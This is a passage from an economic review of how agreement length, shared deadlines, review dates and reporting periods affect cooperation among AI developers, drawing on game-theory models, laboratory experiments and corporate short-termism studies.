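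Longer agreements postpone the hold-up problem. Stricter limits towards the end of an agreement reduce it, because a country with a tight limit needs more clean energy. For the same reason, a short agreement should demand deeper cuts than a long one. But nobody knows which limits will be right decades from now, so the best length is a compromise. In Harstad's model, the best length is shorter when uncertainty is greater, and longer when the hold-up problem is worse or when other countries get more of the benefit of each country's research.

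For AI, these considerations conflict sharply. Safety research often benefits rivals who did not fund it, which favours a long agreement, while the speed at which AI systems change favours a short one. Harstad describes a way to get some of the benefits of both by keeping the old commitments in force until the parties agree on new ones. The parties set strict limits at first and relax them at the review in light of what they have learned. Each has a reason to invest in the meantime, because a country that could tolerate the strict limits has a stronger bargaining position.

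An agreement of this kind has a common review date but no end date, so it also avoids the problem of the final year. But it relies on the strict limits being binding if the talks fail. In this part of the analysis, Harstad assumes that countries keep to the limits they sign, whereas a voluntary commitment by an AI company gives much weaker assurance of compliance.

### How length affects who joins

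Countries may also refuse to sign, and a simple example in Harstad shows how quickly this limits an agreement. Each unit a country contributes is worth 1 to every other country, and contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2. Each member contributes the amount that is best for the group, which is one unit for each fellow member.

In a group of three, each country contributes 2, which lowers its own payoff by 2, and receives 4 from the other two, so it ends up with 2. If it left, the other two would contribute only 1 each and it would receive 2 without contributing, so it would gain nothing by leaving. In a group of four, each country contributes 3 and ends up with 4.5, but a country that left would receive 6 from the other three. Groups larger than three are therefore unstable.

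Letting countries choose how long an agreement lasts can change this, as Battaglini and Harstad (2016) show in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*. If every expected member joins, the group signs a long agreement. If one country stays away, the others may sign a short one in the hope that it will join next time. Short agreements discourage investment, which also hurts the absent country, so it has more reason to join. This can raise the limit on membership well above three. With a discount factor of 0.9, and a marginal cost of technology that rises 1.2 times as fast as the marginal value of energy falls, the formula allows up to nine members.

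The threat depends on investments that take a long time to pay off. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a second technology that countries can build quickly. If this technology is cheap enough, short agreements no longer do much harm, and large groups become unstable again. By analogy, a developer that stays out of a safety agreement might worry if its absence led the others to cut back on slow, basic safety research. It would worry less if their safety work consisted mostly of measures they could buy within weeks.

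### Promises that wait for others

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 about whether he would call for a pause that all his competitors joined. He said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange.

Both chief executives were describing a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if named others do the same. John Bunzl's Simultaneous Policy campaign proposes one for governments. Each government would pledge to adopt certain policies only once enough others had made the same pledge, and they would then all act at the same time.

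A developer that runs the safety programme described earlier gains 24 over five years if its rival matches it and loses 36 if not. If staying out has a payoff of zero, this is an assurance game, in which each side wants to take part as long as the other does. Without a conditional pledge, a developer should start only if it sees at least a 60 percent chance that its rival will follow. With one, it gains 24 if the rival pledges too and loses nothing if the rival refuses, so it can safely pledge even if it hardly trusts its rival.

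The pledge removes the risk of starting alone, but not the gain from cheating later. In the annual game above, where a cheat earns 5, suppose the careful developer takes L years to find out. Cooperation holds only if δ^L is at least one half, where δ is the discount factor. It can survive a delay of three years if δ is 0.8, but only one year if δ is 0.6. A clause that cancels the pledge when somebody breaks it therefore helps only if the others notice in time.

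Rivals that stay outside the agreement are another problem. If the developer's loss to rivals shrinks in proportion to the number that join, the developer breaks even over five years once 60 percent of them have joined. A pledge that takes effect with fewer would therefore start at a loss. Requiring more rivals to join first protects the members better but makes it easier for a few rivals to block the agreement.

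A high threshold can also discourage free riding. In the example with four countries, each would rather stay out and receive 6 than join and receive 4.5. If the pledge takes effect only when all four have signed, a country that stays out gets nothing, so all four should sign. But the other three would still gain 2 each by going ahead without the fourth, and a country that expects this will refuse to sign. The threshold works only if the signatories cannot easily lower it afterwards.

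Unequal costs cause similar trouble. A developer that has to pay 17 a quarter in the first year, instead of 10, loses 4 over the five years even if everyone takes part. It will not sign without compensation or easier terms, and if the pledge requires everyone to sign, its refusal can stop the others from going ahead.

### A shared date for stopping

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* analyses further difficulties with promises to stop development permanently. Even if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the two cannot simply agree to stop together at an early date, because both know that a firm gains by developing a little longer once its rival has stopped. They can stop together only at the upper limit of the race, where developing further is too risky even for a firm whose rival has stopped. An earlier shared date would need some penalty for developing past it.

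A shared date is more useful when news travels slowly and each firm fears its rival may never stop. A firm could stop first and hope its rival follows, or both could stop on a date they know in advance. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's future is worth 10 if both stop now, about 1.2 if both race until disaster, and 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does.

How much trust each method requires depends on how long news of a stop takes to travel, compared with the average time a race takes to end in disaster. If the news takes twice as long on average, the formulas imply that a firm will stop on the shared date if it sees at least a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all, and will stop first if it sees at least a 17 percent chance. If the news takes half as long, the thresholds are 18 percent for a shared date and 8 percent for stopping first.

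The order reverses because when news arrives quickly, a developer is more tempted to let the date pass and wait for proof that the rival has stopped, but going first is also safer. At a confidence of about 8 percent, neither method works if the average delay is between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 times the average length of a race.

The percentages are low because the race in this illustration is so dangerous that continuing it is worth very little. The comparison still suggests that a shared date is most valuable where developers cannot check each other quickly. If they can, one developer might do better to stop publicly and let the others follow. But these results apply only to permanent stops. An agreement with an end date would allow firms to restart, a case that Fudenberg and Koh leave to future work.

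### A shared date for release

Agreeing on when to release a product is less drastic than agreeing to stop. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can either release an AI product immediately or test it first and release it in the next period. Suppose each product has an 80 percent chance of being safe and earning 1, and a 20 percent chance of being unsafe and costing its maker 5. A firm that releases alone without testing loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If both release without testing, they split the market and lose 0.1 each on average. Tests would reveal any fault, so the firms' combined earnings are highest if both test first.

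But a firm that releases first keeps more than half of the later market if both products turn out safe. If their risks are moderately correlated, the chance that both are safe is 72 percent. The size of the first firm's later share determines what a shared date has to achieve.

| Market share the early firm keeps | Expected later gain from going first | What the firms do | What a date before which nobody may release would need |
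|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07 | Both wait | Nothing, since they wait anyway |
| 70% | 0.14 | Both wait or both rush | Confidence that the other will wait |
| 80% | 0.22 | Both rush | A penalty for early release |

The penalty in the last row can be small. A firm that expects its rival to respect the date gains only 0.016 by releasing early, because it bears the whole first-period loss itself. The gain rises to 0.116 if it expects its rival to rush too. A credible shared date therefore cuts the required penalty to about one-seventh of what it would otherwise be.

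If tests are poor and the products are very similar, the firms may instead wait to learn from each other's releases, and requiring both to release on the same date would end the waiting. But Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do great harm to society, it is usually best for neither firm to release early. A shared date for risky systems should therefore set the earliest permitted release and leave firms free to take longer.

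The temptation to break a shared date looks larger in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that also models two firms. Quality and safety improve with development time, and the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market. In Qi's numerical example, the first release comes at time 0.38 when the firms race, whereas a firm without rivals would wait until 2.40. Each firm earns 0.21 in the race, whether it releases first or second, and would earn 0.36 if both released at 2.40. But a firm that released just before the shared date would earn 0.50, so the penalty for breaking the agreement would have to exceed 0.14 to deter this. Qi concludes that without a penalty, firms ignore such commitments.

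Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period between announcement and release can make products less safe. If a regulator reviews a frozen version of the model, the firm cannot improve it during the wait. According to the paper, firms then race to announce instead of to release. With a waiting period of 0.19, they announce at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, but quality falls from 32 to 17 percent of its maximum.

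The paper's payoffs do not seem to support this result. The waiting period reduces every payoff by the same proportion, whichever firm goes first and whenever it announces, so it gives neither firm a reason to announce earlier. With those payoffs, the firms would announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57, and quality would be the same as before.

The concern could still be justified for other reasons. If investors or customers reward the announcement itself, firms may announce models that are not ready. And if all the firms aim for one fixed release date, each week spent reviewing a frozen model leaves one week less for development. Qi accepts that a delay may help if developers can keep improving the model during the review.

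Qi's preferred rule is a minimum standard that every model must meet before release, however long that takes. A firm gains nothing by hurrying to announce a model that cannot meet it. Developers could combine this standard with an agreed earliest release date, so that a model that is not ready by then comes out later.

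## Laboratory experiments on horizons and cooperation

Models assume that firms calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Experiments show what people do when they face a rival or a deadline, or see results often, usually with a few pounds or dollars at stake. Several experiments vary the time horizon, but the one that most resembles an AI race does not.

### A race between two companies

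Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development and then saw the other's choice. A safe choice moved a company one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the companies were level, each got 50 points.

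Only a winner could have an accident. A winner who had always chosen unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the treatment, and one who had chosen unsafe half the time faced half that risk. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished.

Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but about 56 percent of choices were unsafe in both treatments. A separate test of how much people liked to gamble did not predict their choices. In a treatment added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, 64 percent of choices were unsafe. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for people's backgrounds and for the influence of partners on each other. Backgrounds may well matter,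 since 69 percent of the participants in the 10 percent treatment were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. If a player had just chosen safe and the rival unsafe, the odds that the player would now choose unsafe were about 80 percent higher than if both had chosen safe. In a second analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the increase was about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance.

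The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis excludes each player's first move. After choosing unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea that people copy a reckless rival, and less to the idea that they take risks to catch up.

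### Why the ending matters in this race

The payoffs help to explain the behaviour. The table shows what players who never change their choice earn on average over nine rounds, the expected length of the race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

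At 10 percent, a player earns more by racing than by playing safe, whatever the rival does, and two players who race earn slightly more than two who play safe. At 60 and 90 percent, a player who must choose once and for all prefers to match the rival's choice, whether that is to race or to play safe. This is the assurance game from the theory of conditional promises.

But players could also choose unsafe just once. In the 60 percent treatment, a player who does so in one of nine rounds, against a rival who is always safe, wins the whole prize with less than a 7 percent chance of an accident. That is worth about 103 points, compared with 59 for staying level with the rival. The best time to do it would be the last round, when the rival can no longer respond.

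Players could not plan this because they never knew which round would be the last. Every race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. All three treatments used this rule, and both players in each pair knew it. Because the horizon was always shared and never varied, the experiment cannot show whether a shared horizon makes people more careful. It also leaves out any disaster that would hurt both companies, which is the source of caution in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh.

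### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race with the same hidden ending. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

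Each model's play also varied much less than people's. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play and left 13 percent of the players' records unsorted. People used all eleven patterns, while at least 93 percent of each Claude model's records fell into two. A model with an average similar to people's could still behave quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure, but a rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did next, only weakly predicted what the model did.

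Changing how the models' instructions described the company's executive, from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent.

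Simulated players are cheap, so they could help find mistakes in an experiment's design. These results give little reason to use them in place of people, let alone company boards.

### Known and unknown endings

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Some pairs knew that their game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. For others, a die roll after each round determined whether the game continued, with the chances set so that games would last one, two or four rounds on average.

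| Average length of four rounds | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known end | 35% | 11% |
| Unknown end | 46% | 35% |

In the last round of the four-round game, people cooperated about as rarely as people who met only once. They also cooperated less from the start than people who didn't know when their game would end, as if they were anticipating the last round. The difference was larger in the shorter games, where 13 percent cooperated in the first round when the end was known, compared with 31 percent when it was unknown.

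Both kinds of pair shared a horizon of the same expected length, so sharing one cannot explain the difference. The difference came from the possibility of another round. This supports the theoretical case for giving AI developers a common review date rather than a common expiry date.

An unknown ending was far from enough to ensure cooperation, though. Dal Bó tested two games with different payoffs. By the usual calculation, cooperation can last in the first if the chance of another round is at least 45 percent, and in the second if it is at least 54 percent. When the chance was 50 percent, both players cooperated in 19 percent of rounds in the first game and 3 percent in the second. Even when the chance was 75 percent, enough for cooperation in both games, both players cooperated in only 21 to 26 percent of rounds and both defected in nearly half.

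Practice does not reliably lead people to cooperate. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each participant play between 23 and 77 games with uncertain endings. Cooperation faded with experience where the payoffs could not sustain it. Even where they could, people often failed to cooperate. They concluded in an earlier version of the paper that economists should not assume people will take the opportunity to cooperate. A long future makes an agreement possible but does not ensure that the parties will start cooperating.

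### How cooperation breaks down before a deadline

A longer fixed term can help people start cooperating, even though they know when it will end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games, each with a known length of four or eight rounds, and randomly reassigned partners between games. One set of payoffs made cooperation fairly safe, and another made it risky.

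They explain first-round choices by how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate. Suppose the other player either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects. Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 a round and mutual defection 0. Cooperating with a defector costs ℓ once, after which the player stops. Cheating a cooperator brings 1 + g once and nothing afterwards, whereas cooperating throughout a game of H rounds brings H. A player should start by cooperating if the chance that the other is a cooperator is at least

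ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

The required confidence is about 85 percent in the short game with risky payoffs, 19 percent in the long game with safer ones, and close to 40 percent in both the long risky game and the short safer game. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40 and 60 percent in both of those last two games. If people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason backwards from a distant end, the long risky game should have had more cooperation than the short safer one. Length seems to matter because it gives cooperation more time to make up for the risk of starting.

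The same holds for the safety programme in the opening example. A board that judges the programme at five years needs a 60 percent chance that the rival will match it. A board that judges at seven years would gain 56 if the rival matched it and lose 28 otherwise, so a one-in-three chance would be enough.

The fixed end still reduced cooperation in later rounds. In the long game with safer payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent with practice, while cooperation near the end fell. Cooperation lasted about six of the eight rounds in early games, but only four or five in later games. People were learning to trust each other at the start and to defect before their partner did.

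Embrey and colleagues review older work that found the same drift. In ten-round games run by Selten and Stoecker (1986), people planned to defect in round 9.2 on average in the thirteenth game, and in round 7.4 by the twenty-fifth. But when Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays, cooperation mostly levelled off by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected first, even though this cost them money.

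AI developers will not sign dozens of short agreements with changing partners, so the early games are probably the better guide to their first agreement. Judging by those games, a fixed-term agreement would work for longer than backward induction predicts and then weaken towards the end. Later agreements could work less well if developers learn from the first one that they gain by leaving early.

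Two other experiments in the same review are relevant to designing an agreement. Schneider and Weber (2013) let players choose how long to stay together. People who would cooperate if their partner did were more likely to commit to long relationships, and players cooperated more in long relationships they had chosen than in ones the experimenters had imposed. Rivals might therefore learn something about a developer's intentions from its willingness to sign for five years. Friedman and Oprea (2012) found that players cooperated much more when they could respond to each other continuously instead of once a round. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that fast detection makes it easier to keep to a slower pace.

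### Reaching a target by a date

Some experiments give a group a shared deadline and a shared risk of loss. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave students in groups of six €40 each and ten rounds to pay into a common fund. If a group had not raised €120 by the end, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent.

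A common deadline was therefore not enough unless people also believed that the danger was large. They also needed to know roughly where the danger began. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups generally avoided a catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. AI developers face an uncertain threshold, since nobody knows what level of capability, or how little safety work, would make a disaster likely.

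In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel, Milinski and colleagues (2013) varied the delay before success paid off, but did not compare different deadlines. When the benefit was decades away and would go mostly to other people, every group missed its contribution target. A seven-week delay reduced success by less. The long delay changed both when the benefit came and who received it, so impatience may explain only part of the failure. The benefits of AI developers' safety research also often come late and go to others.

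### How often people see their results

The experiments described so far vary how long people interact. Others vary how often people see and judge their results, which is closer to the evaluation horizon of a board or an investor.

Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, found that people who evaluated their returns more often took less risk. Participants had money to bet in each of nine rounds. A bet had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake and otherwise lost it, for an average gain of about 17% of the stake. One group bet and saw the result every round. The other set its bets for three rounds at a time and saw the combined result.

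Benartzi and Thaler's theory predicts this result. A single round ends in a loss two times out of three, but the total over three rounds is a loss only 30 percent of the time.

The effect also appears in markets. Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2003), in *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, found that risky assets sold for significantly more when traders saw results less often and had less freedom to change their holdings.

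Beshears and colleagues (2017) did not find the effect when they used smaller, more realistic gains and losses and paid participants more than $200,000 in total. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, then retested it with students in the Netherlands and Austria. They separately varied the size of the returns, the way returns accumulated and the number of rounds, and found the effect in every condition. Their sample was larger than those in almost all earlier studies and they registered their plan in advance, so the effect is probably real, at least for students who invest on their own.

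Competition can reverse this effect. *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012) repeated the experiment with 160 students who kept what they earned. It then put another 120 into groups of three, in which only the student with the most money after nine rounds won a prize.

| Average bet out of 100 | Results every round | Results every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students keep their own earnings | 49 | 59 |
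| Only the best of three wins, rounds 1–6 | 56 | 47 |
| Only the best of three wins, all rounds | 60 | 55 |

In the tournament, students who saw results more often took more risk. The difference is statistically significant over the first six rounds (p = 0.03) but weaker over all nine (p = 0.09). Students who were behind took significantly more risk than those who were ahead. This is better evidence of gambling to catch up than the AI race experiment provides.

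The difference disappeared in the last three rounds. When only the winner got paid, students who saw results every three rounds raised their average bet from 43 in the first block to 70 in the last. Students who saw results just as often but kept their own earnings raised theirs only from 55 to 63. A shared final date seems to have encouraged students to gamble more at the end when only the winner got paid.

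It is unclear which choice is the risky one for an AI developer. Safety research resembles the bet in that its costs appear in every quarterly report and its gains come later, if at all. A board that reviewed results less often might therefore approve more of it. But releasing a poorly tested model is also a gamble, and the same board might approve more such releases. The tournament result suggests that less frequent comparison with rivals could discourage these gambles, at least until the contest nears its end.

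These experiments also vary feedback and commitment together. People who see results only every three rounds must commit to their choices for three rounds, so either the less frequent feedback or the longer commitment could explain their behaviour. An agreement among AI developers could change one without the other, for instance by keeping quarterly reports but fixing safety budgets for two years.

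### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares rivals who have different evaluation periods with rivals who share one. In the tournament, all the students in a group saw results equally often. The AI race could be adapted to make this comparison, but safety would have to become an investment that costs money first and pays off later.

Suppose each player runs a company that can start a safety programme, which costs 3 points in the first round and returns 1 point in every later round. While its rival has no such programme, the company also loses half a point in sales each round, which the rival does not gain. The company's board reviews the programme after three, six or nine rounds and dismisses the player if the programme has lost money.

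| Rounds until the review | Total if the rival matches | Total if the rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 6 | +2 | −1 |
| 9 | +5 | +0.5 |

A player with a three-round board should refuse the programme, and one with a nine-round board should accept it whatever the rival does. A player with a six-round board should accept only if the rival is likely to match.

The experiment would need four kinds of pair: two three-round boards, two nine-round boards, one of each, and two six-round boards. Comparing nine-round players who face a nine-round rival with those who face a three-round rival would show how much a rival's horizon matters when a player's own stays the same. Comparing the unequal pairs with the six-round pairs would test the effect of a common horizon without changing the average. In theory, one company in an unequal pair invests in safety, while in a six-round pair both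 do or neither does, depending on whether the players trust each other. Compromising on a common horizon could therefore lose the safety work that the more patient company would have done alone.

All players should see their results every round, so that only the review period differs. The race should last at least eighteen rounds and then end at random, to keep last-round behaviour out of the main comparison. In one extra group, players could have six-round reviews staggered by three rounds, to test whether the review dates need to match. Another group could add the 100-point prize, to test whether the programme survives stronger competition.

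Detecting a difference as large as the one between the 10 and 60 percent treatments in the original race would take about 135 participants for each kind of pair, or 540 in all, and somewhat more because partners influence each other. Paying 540 people the original study's maximum of £7 each would cost less than £4,000.

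## Surveys and market studies of short-term pressure on companies

Company managers risk their jobs and the value of their shares, far more than the few pounds at stake in laboratory experiments. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether these risks make companies turn down spending that would pay off later. Most of the evidence concerns research, factories and equipment, but a smaller group of studies covers injuries, faulty products and pollution, which are closer to safety.

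### Why managers cut useful spending when nobody is fooled

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models how pressure for quick profits can lead managers to give up good investments, even when investors value shares rationally and managers care about long-run earnings. This happens because managers also care about today's share price and investors cannot see everything managers spend. Managers may care about the price because they plan to sell some shares, because they fear a takeover or because the company will need to issue new shares.

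Suppose a company could spend 10 this year on testing that would save it 14 next year. Its owners require a return of 10 percent, so the testing is worthwhile. But investors see only the total profit, and they cannot tell a company that spent 10 on testing from one whose business got worse by 10. They have learned that about half of any change in profit is permanent. So if profit is 10 lower than they expected, they expect 5 less in every later year and value the company at 50 less.

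A manager who owned the whole company and never sold would pay for the testing, because it would cost 10 now and save 14 next year, which is worth 12.7 today. If the same manager planned to sell 5 percent of the shares this year, the lower share price would cost another 2.5, and the manager would keep only 95 percent of the saving, or 12.1. The testing would then cost 12.5 and return 12.1, so the manager would cancel it. The comparison is the same for a manager with a smaller stake.

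In general, the manager turns down any hidden one-year investment that returns less than h, where

1 + h = (1 + r)(1 + sw/r) / (1 − s)

Here r is the return that the owners require, s is the share of the holding that the manager expects to sell, and w is the weight that investors put on this year's profit when they forecast later ones. With r at 10 percent, the formula gives these minimum returns:

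| Share of holding sold this year | Investors put little weight on current profit (w = 0.1) | Investors put a lot of weight on it (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 22% | 45% |
| 10% | 34% | 83% |

Investors in the model know that managers inflate profits in this way, and they allow for it. But a manager who stopped would report less than investors expected, and the share price would fall. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between managers and the market. Everybody would be better off without the inflated profits, but if investors trusted managers not to inflate them, each manager would gain by doing so.

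This dilemma is separate from the one between rival developers. Even if every developer began a safety programme on the same day, each would still look less profitable to its own investors unless they could see why. Stein expects managers to spare items that the accounts show clearly, such as new factories, and to cut those that look like ordinary running costs. Extra weeks of testing and staff time spread across product teams are hard to pick out in accounts. An agreement to publish safety budgets in a common format could help more than a common start date, because investors would have less reason to mistake safety work for a weak business.

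Stein gives one suggestive case, that of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that invested in small technology firms through a subsidiary. Until 1985, its reported profits did not include those firms' operating losses. An accounting change then required it to include them. Its investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing. One company is weak evidence, and the new accounts listed the losses separately, which by Stein's reasoning should have softened the effect.

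### What finance executives admit

Managers report much the same behaviour in surveys. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more in late 2003. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55 percent said they would delay a new project, even if the company lost some value as a result.

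In addition, 78 percent of the executives would give up some long-term value to make earnings smoother. Most of these would accept only a small sacrifice, and just 2 percent of all the executives would accept a large one. In an earlier version of the paper, Graham and colleagues put the finding on missed forecasts more starkly, reporting that most managers would avoid starting a project worth more than it cost if it meant missing analysts' forecasts for the quarter.

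*Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that the researchers were surprised that executives preferred these real cuts to changing the accounts within the rules. Accounting scandals such as Enron were recent, so executives may have been unusually wary of anything that looked like manipulation. The survey also records what executives said they would do, not how much they actually cut. But the answers are unflattering, so executives had little reason to exaggerate.

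Of these items, maintenance is probably the most similar to safety. Skipping it saves money immediately, the damage appears later, and outsiders cannot easily tell when a company skips it.

### The returns that companies demand

Companies also look short-sighted in the returns they require from new projects. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) found that large American companies required an average return of 12.2 percent a year after inflation, well above what shareholders had historically earned.

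Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the discount rates that companies around the world mentioned in conference calls with investors. They found that when the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require, fell by one point, companies lowered their discount rates on average by much less than the one point that textbooks assume. As the cost of capital fell over the first two decades of this century, the gap between the two rates widened, and companies with wider gaps went on to invest less.

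The gap between the rate at which a developer can raise money and the return its managers require can decide whether the safety programme in the opening example goes ahead. A developer that can raise money at 8 percent a year and judges results at five years should value the programme at about +12. If its managers insist on a return of 25 percent, they will value it at about −2 and reject it.

Companies may use high discount rates for reasons other than impatience. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, found that companies use them partly because they lack the staff and management time to take on every profitable project. AI developers are short of researchers and computing power, so patient investors alone might not persuade them to accept lower returns.

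Gan's model of the AI race assumes a rate of only 3 percent a year. With three labs, discounting and the shared hazard together add three times the monthly discount rate to the safety gain that a racing lab demands for a month of delay. At 12 percent a year, or 1 percent a month, they would therefore account for about 3 of the 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.75 in Gan's main scenario. Rivalry would still account for most of the race, but patience would matter considerably more. (Required returns include some compensation for risk, so this comparison probably overstates impatience.)

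### Companies before and after a change in reporting

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect when a rule changes for some companies and not for others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, has changed its reporting rules several times, according to its *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The SEC has required annual reports since 1935 and briefly required quarterly sales figures after the Second World War. It introduced half-yearly reports in 1955 and replaced them with quarterly ones in 1970.

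*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compares companies that began reporting more often between 1950 and 1970 with companies whose reporting did not change. This comparison was possible because some companies already reported more often than the rules required, so each rule change affected only part of the market. Companies that began reporting more often reduced their investment relative to the others, by an amount the researchers call economically large. The researchers considered whether frequent reports had merely stopped managers from wasting money, but concluded that short-sightedness fitted the evidence better.

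Frequent reports had benefits too. *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity* (Fu, Kraft and Zhang, 2012) covers much the same period and finds that companies that reported more often could raise money from shareholders more cheaply.

A more recent test in Britain had a different result. From 2007 to 2014, Britain required listed companies to publish statements between their half-yearly reports. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found no significant effect on investment when the rule began. By the end of 2015, after the rule had ended, fewer than 10 percent of companies had stopped publishing the statements, and they did not invest significantly more than those that continued. More analysts followed companies after the rule began, and companies that stopped publishing the statements lost analysts.

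The British change may have been too small to affect investment, since companies could satisfy the rule with a short description of their business instead of full quarterly accounts. The American study covers a bigger change, but from an era with fewer professional investors and much slower news. The half-yearly form of 1955 also required little more than a few lines of an income statement, so even that study is weak evidence about the effects of the long quarterly reports that companies file today.

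American companies have shared a quarterly reporting period since 1970. A shared evaluation horizon can still be short, and if AI developers agreed on a short one, the more patient developers might become as impatient as the rest.

### Changing when managers get paid

Pay schemes affect managers more directly than reporting dates do. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, Flammer and Bansal (2017) studied shareholder votes on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. They compared companies where such proposals narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed, because a company where 51 percent voted in favour should be much like one where 49 percent did. Companies where the proposals pass easily probably differ in many ways from companies where they fail badly.

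Companies that narrowly passed a proposal became more valuable and later more profitable than those that narrowly rejected one. They also invested more in innovation and in relations with employees, customers and other non-shareholders. This comparison is good evidence that passing a proposal caused these differences, but only for companies with closely divided shareholders, where people tend to disagree already about how managers are paid.

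Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, studied the dates on which chief executives can first sell shares they received years earlier. Companies increased their investment more slowly in years when more of the chief executive's shares became available for sale. Boards had usually set these dates long before, so executives are unlikely to have timed them to match a lack of good projects.

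This fits Stein's model, where even a small planned sale changes the manager's choice. It also shows a limit to what developers could achieve by agreeing on dates for their safety commitments. If a chief executive can sell a large block of shares in year two, a review in year five may have little influence on their decisions in year one. Developers could address this by delaying some executive pay until after the shared review.

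### Reasons to doubt that companies are too short-sighted

Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for decades. If these companies had neglected good investments since the 1980s, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits were near record levels as a share of the economy. Investors also paid high prices for shares relative to current earnings, which they would be unlikely to do if they cared only about the next quarter. Private equity and venture capital funds, which hold companies for years, should have earned unusually high returns from the many opportunities others neglected, but Kaplan sees no clear sign of this.

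The argument is good evidence against a general collapse of investment. It is weaker evidence against the idea that companies invest somewhat too little, because profits can stay high for other reasons, such as weak competition. It provides almost no evidence about spending that protects outsiders, because a company that neglects such spending may earn higher profits for years while others bear the harm.

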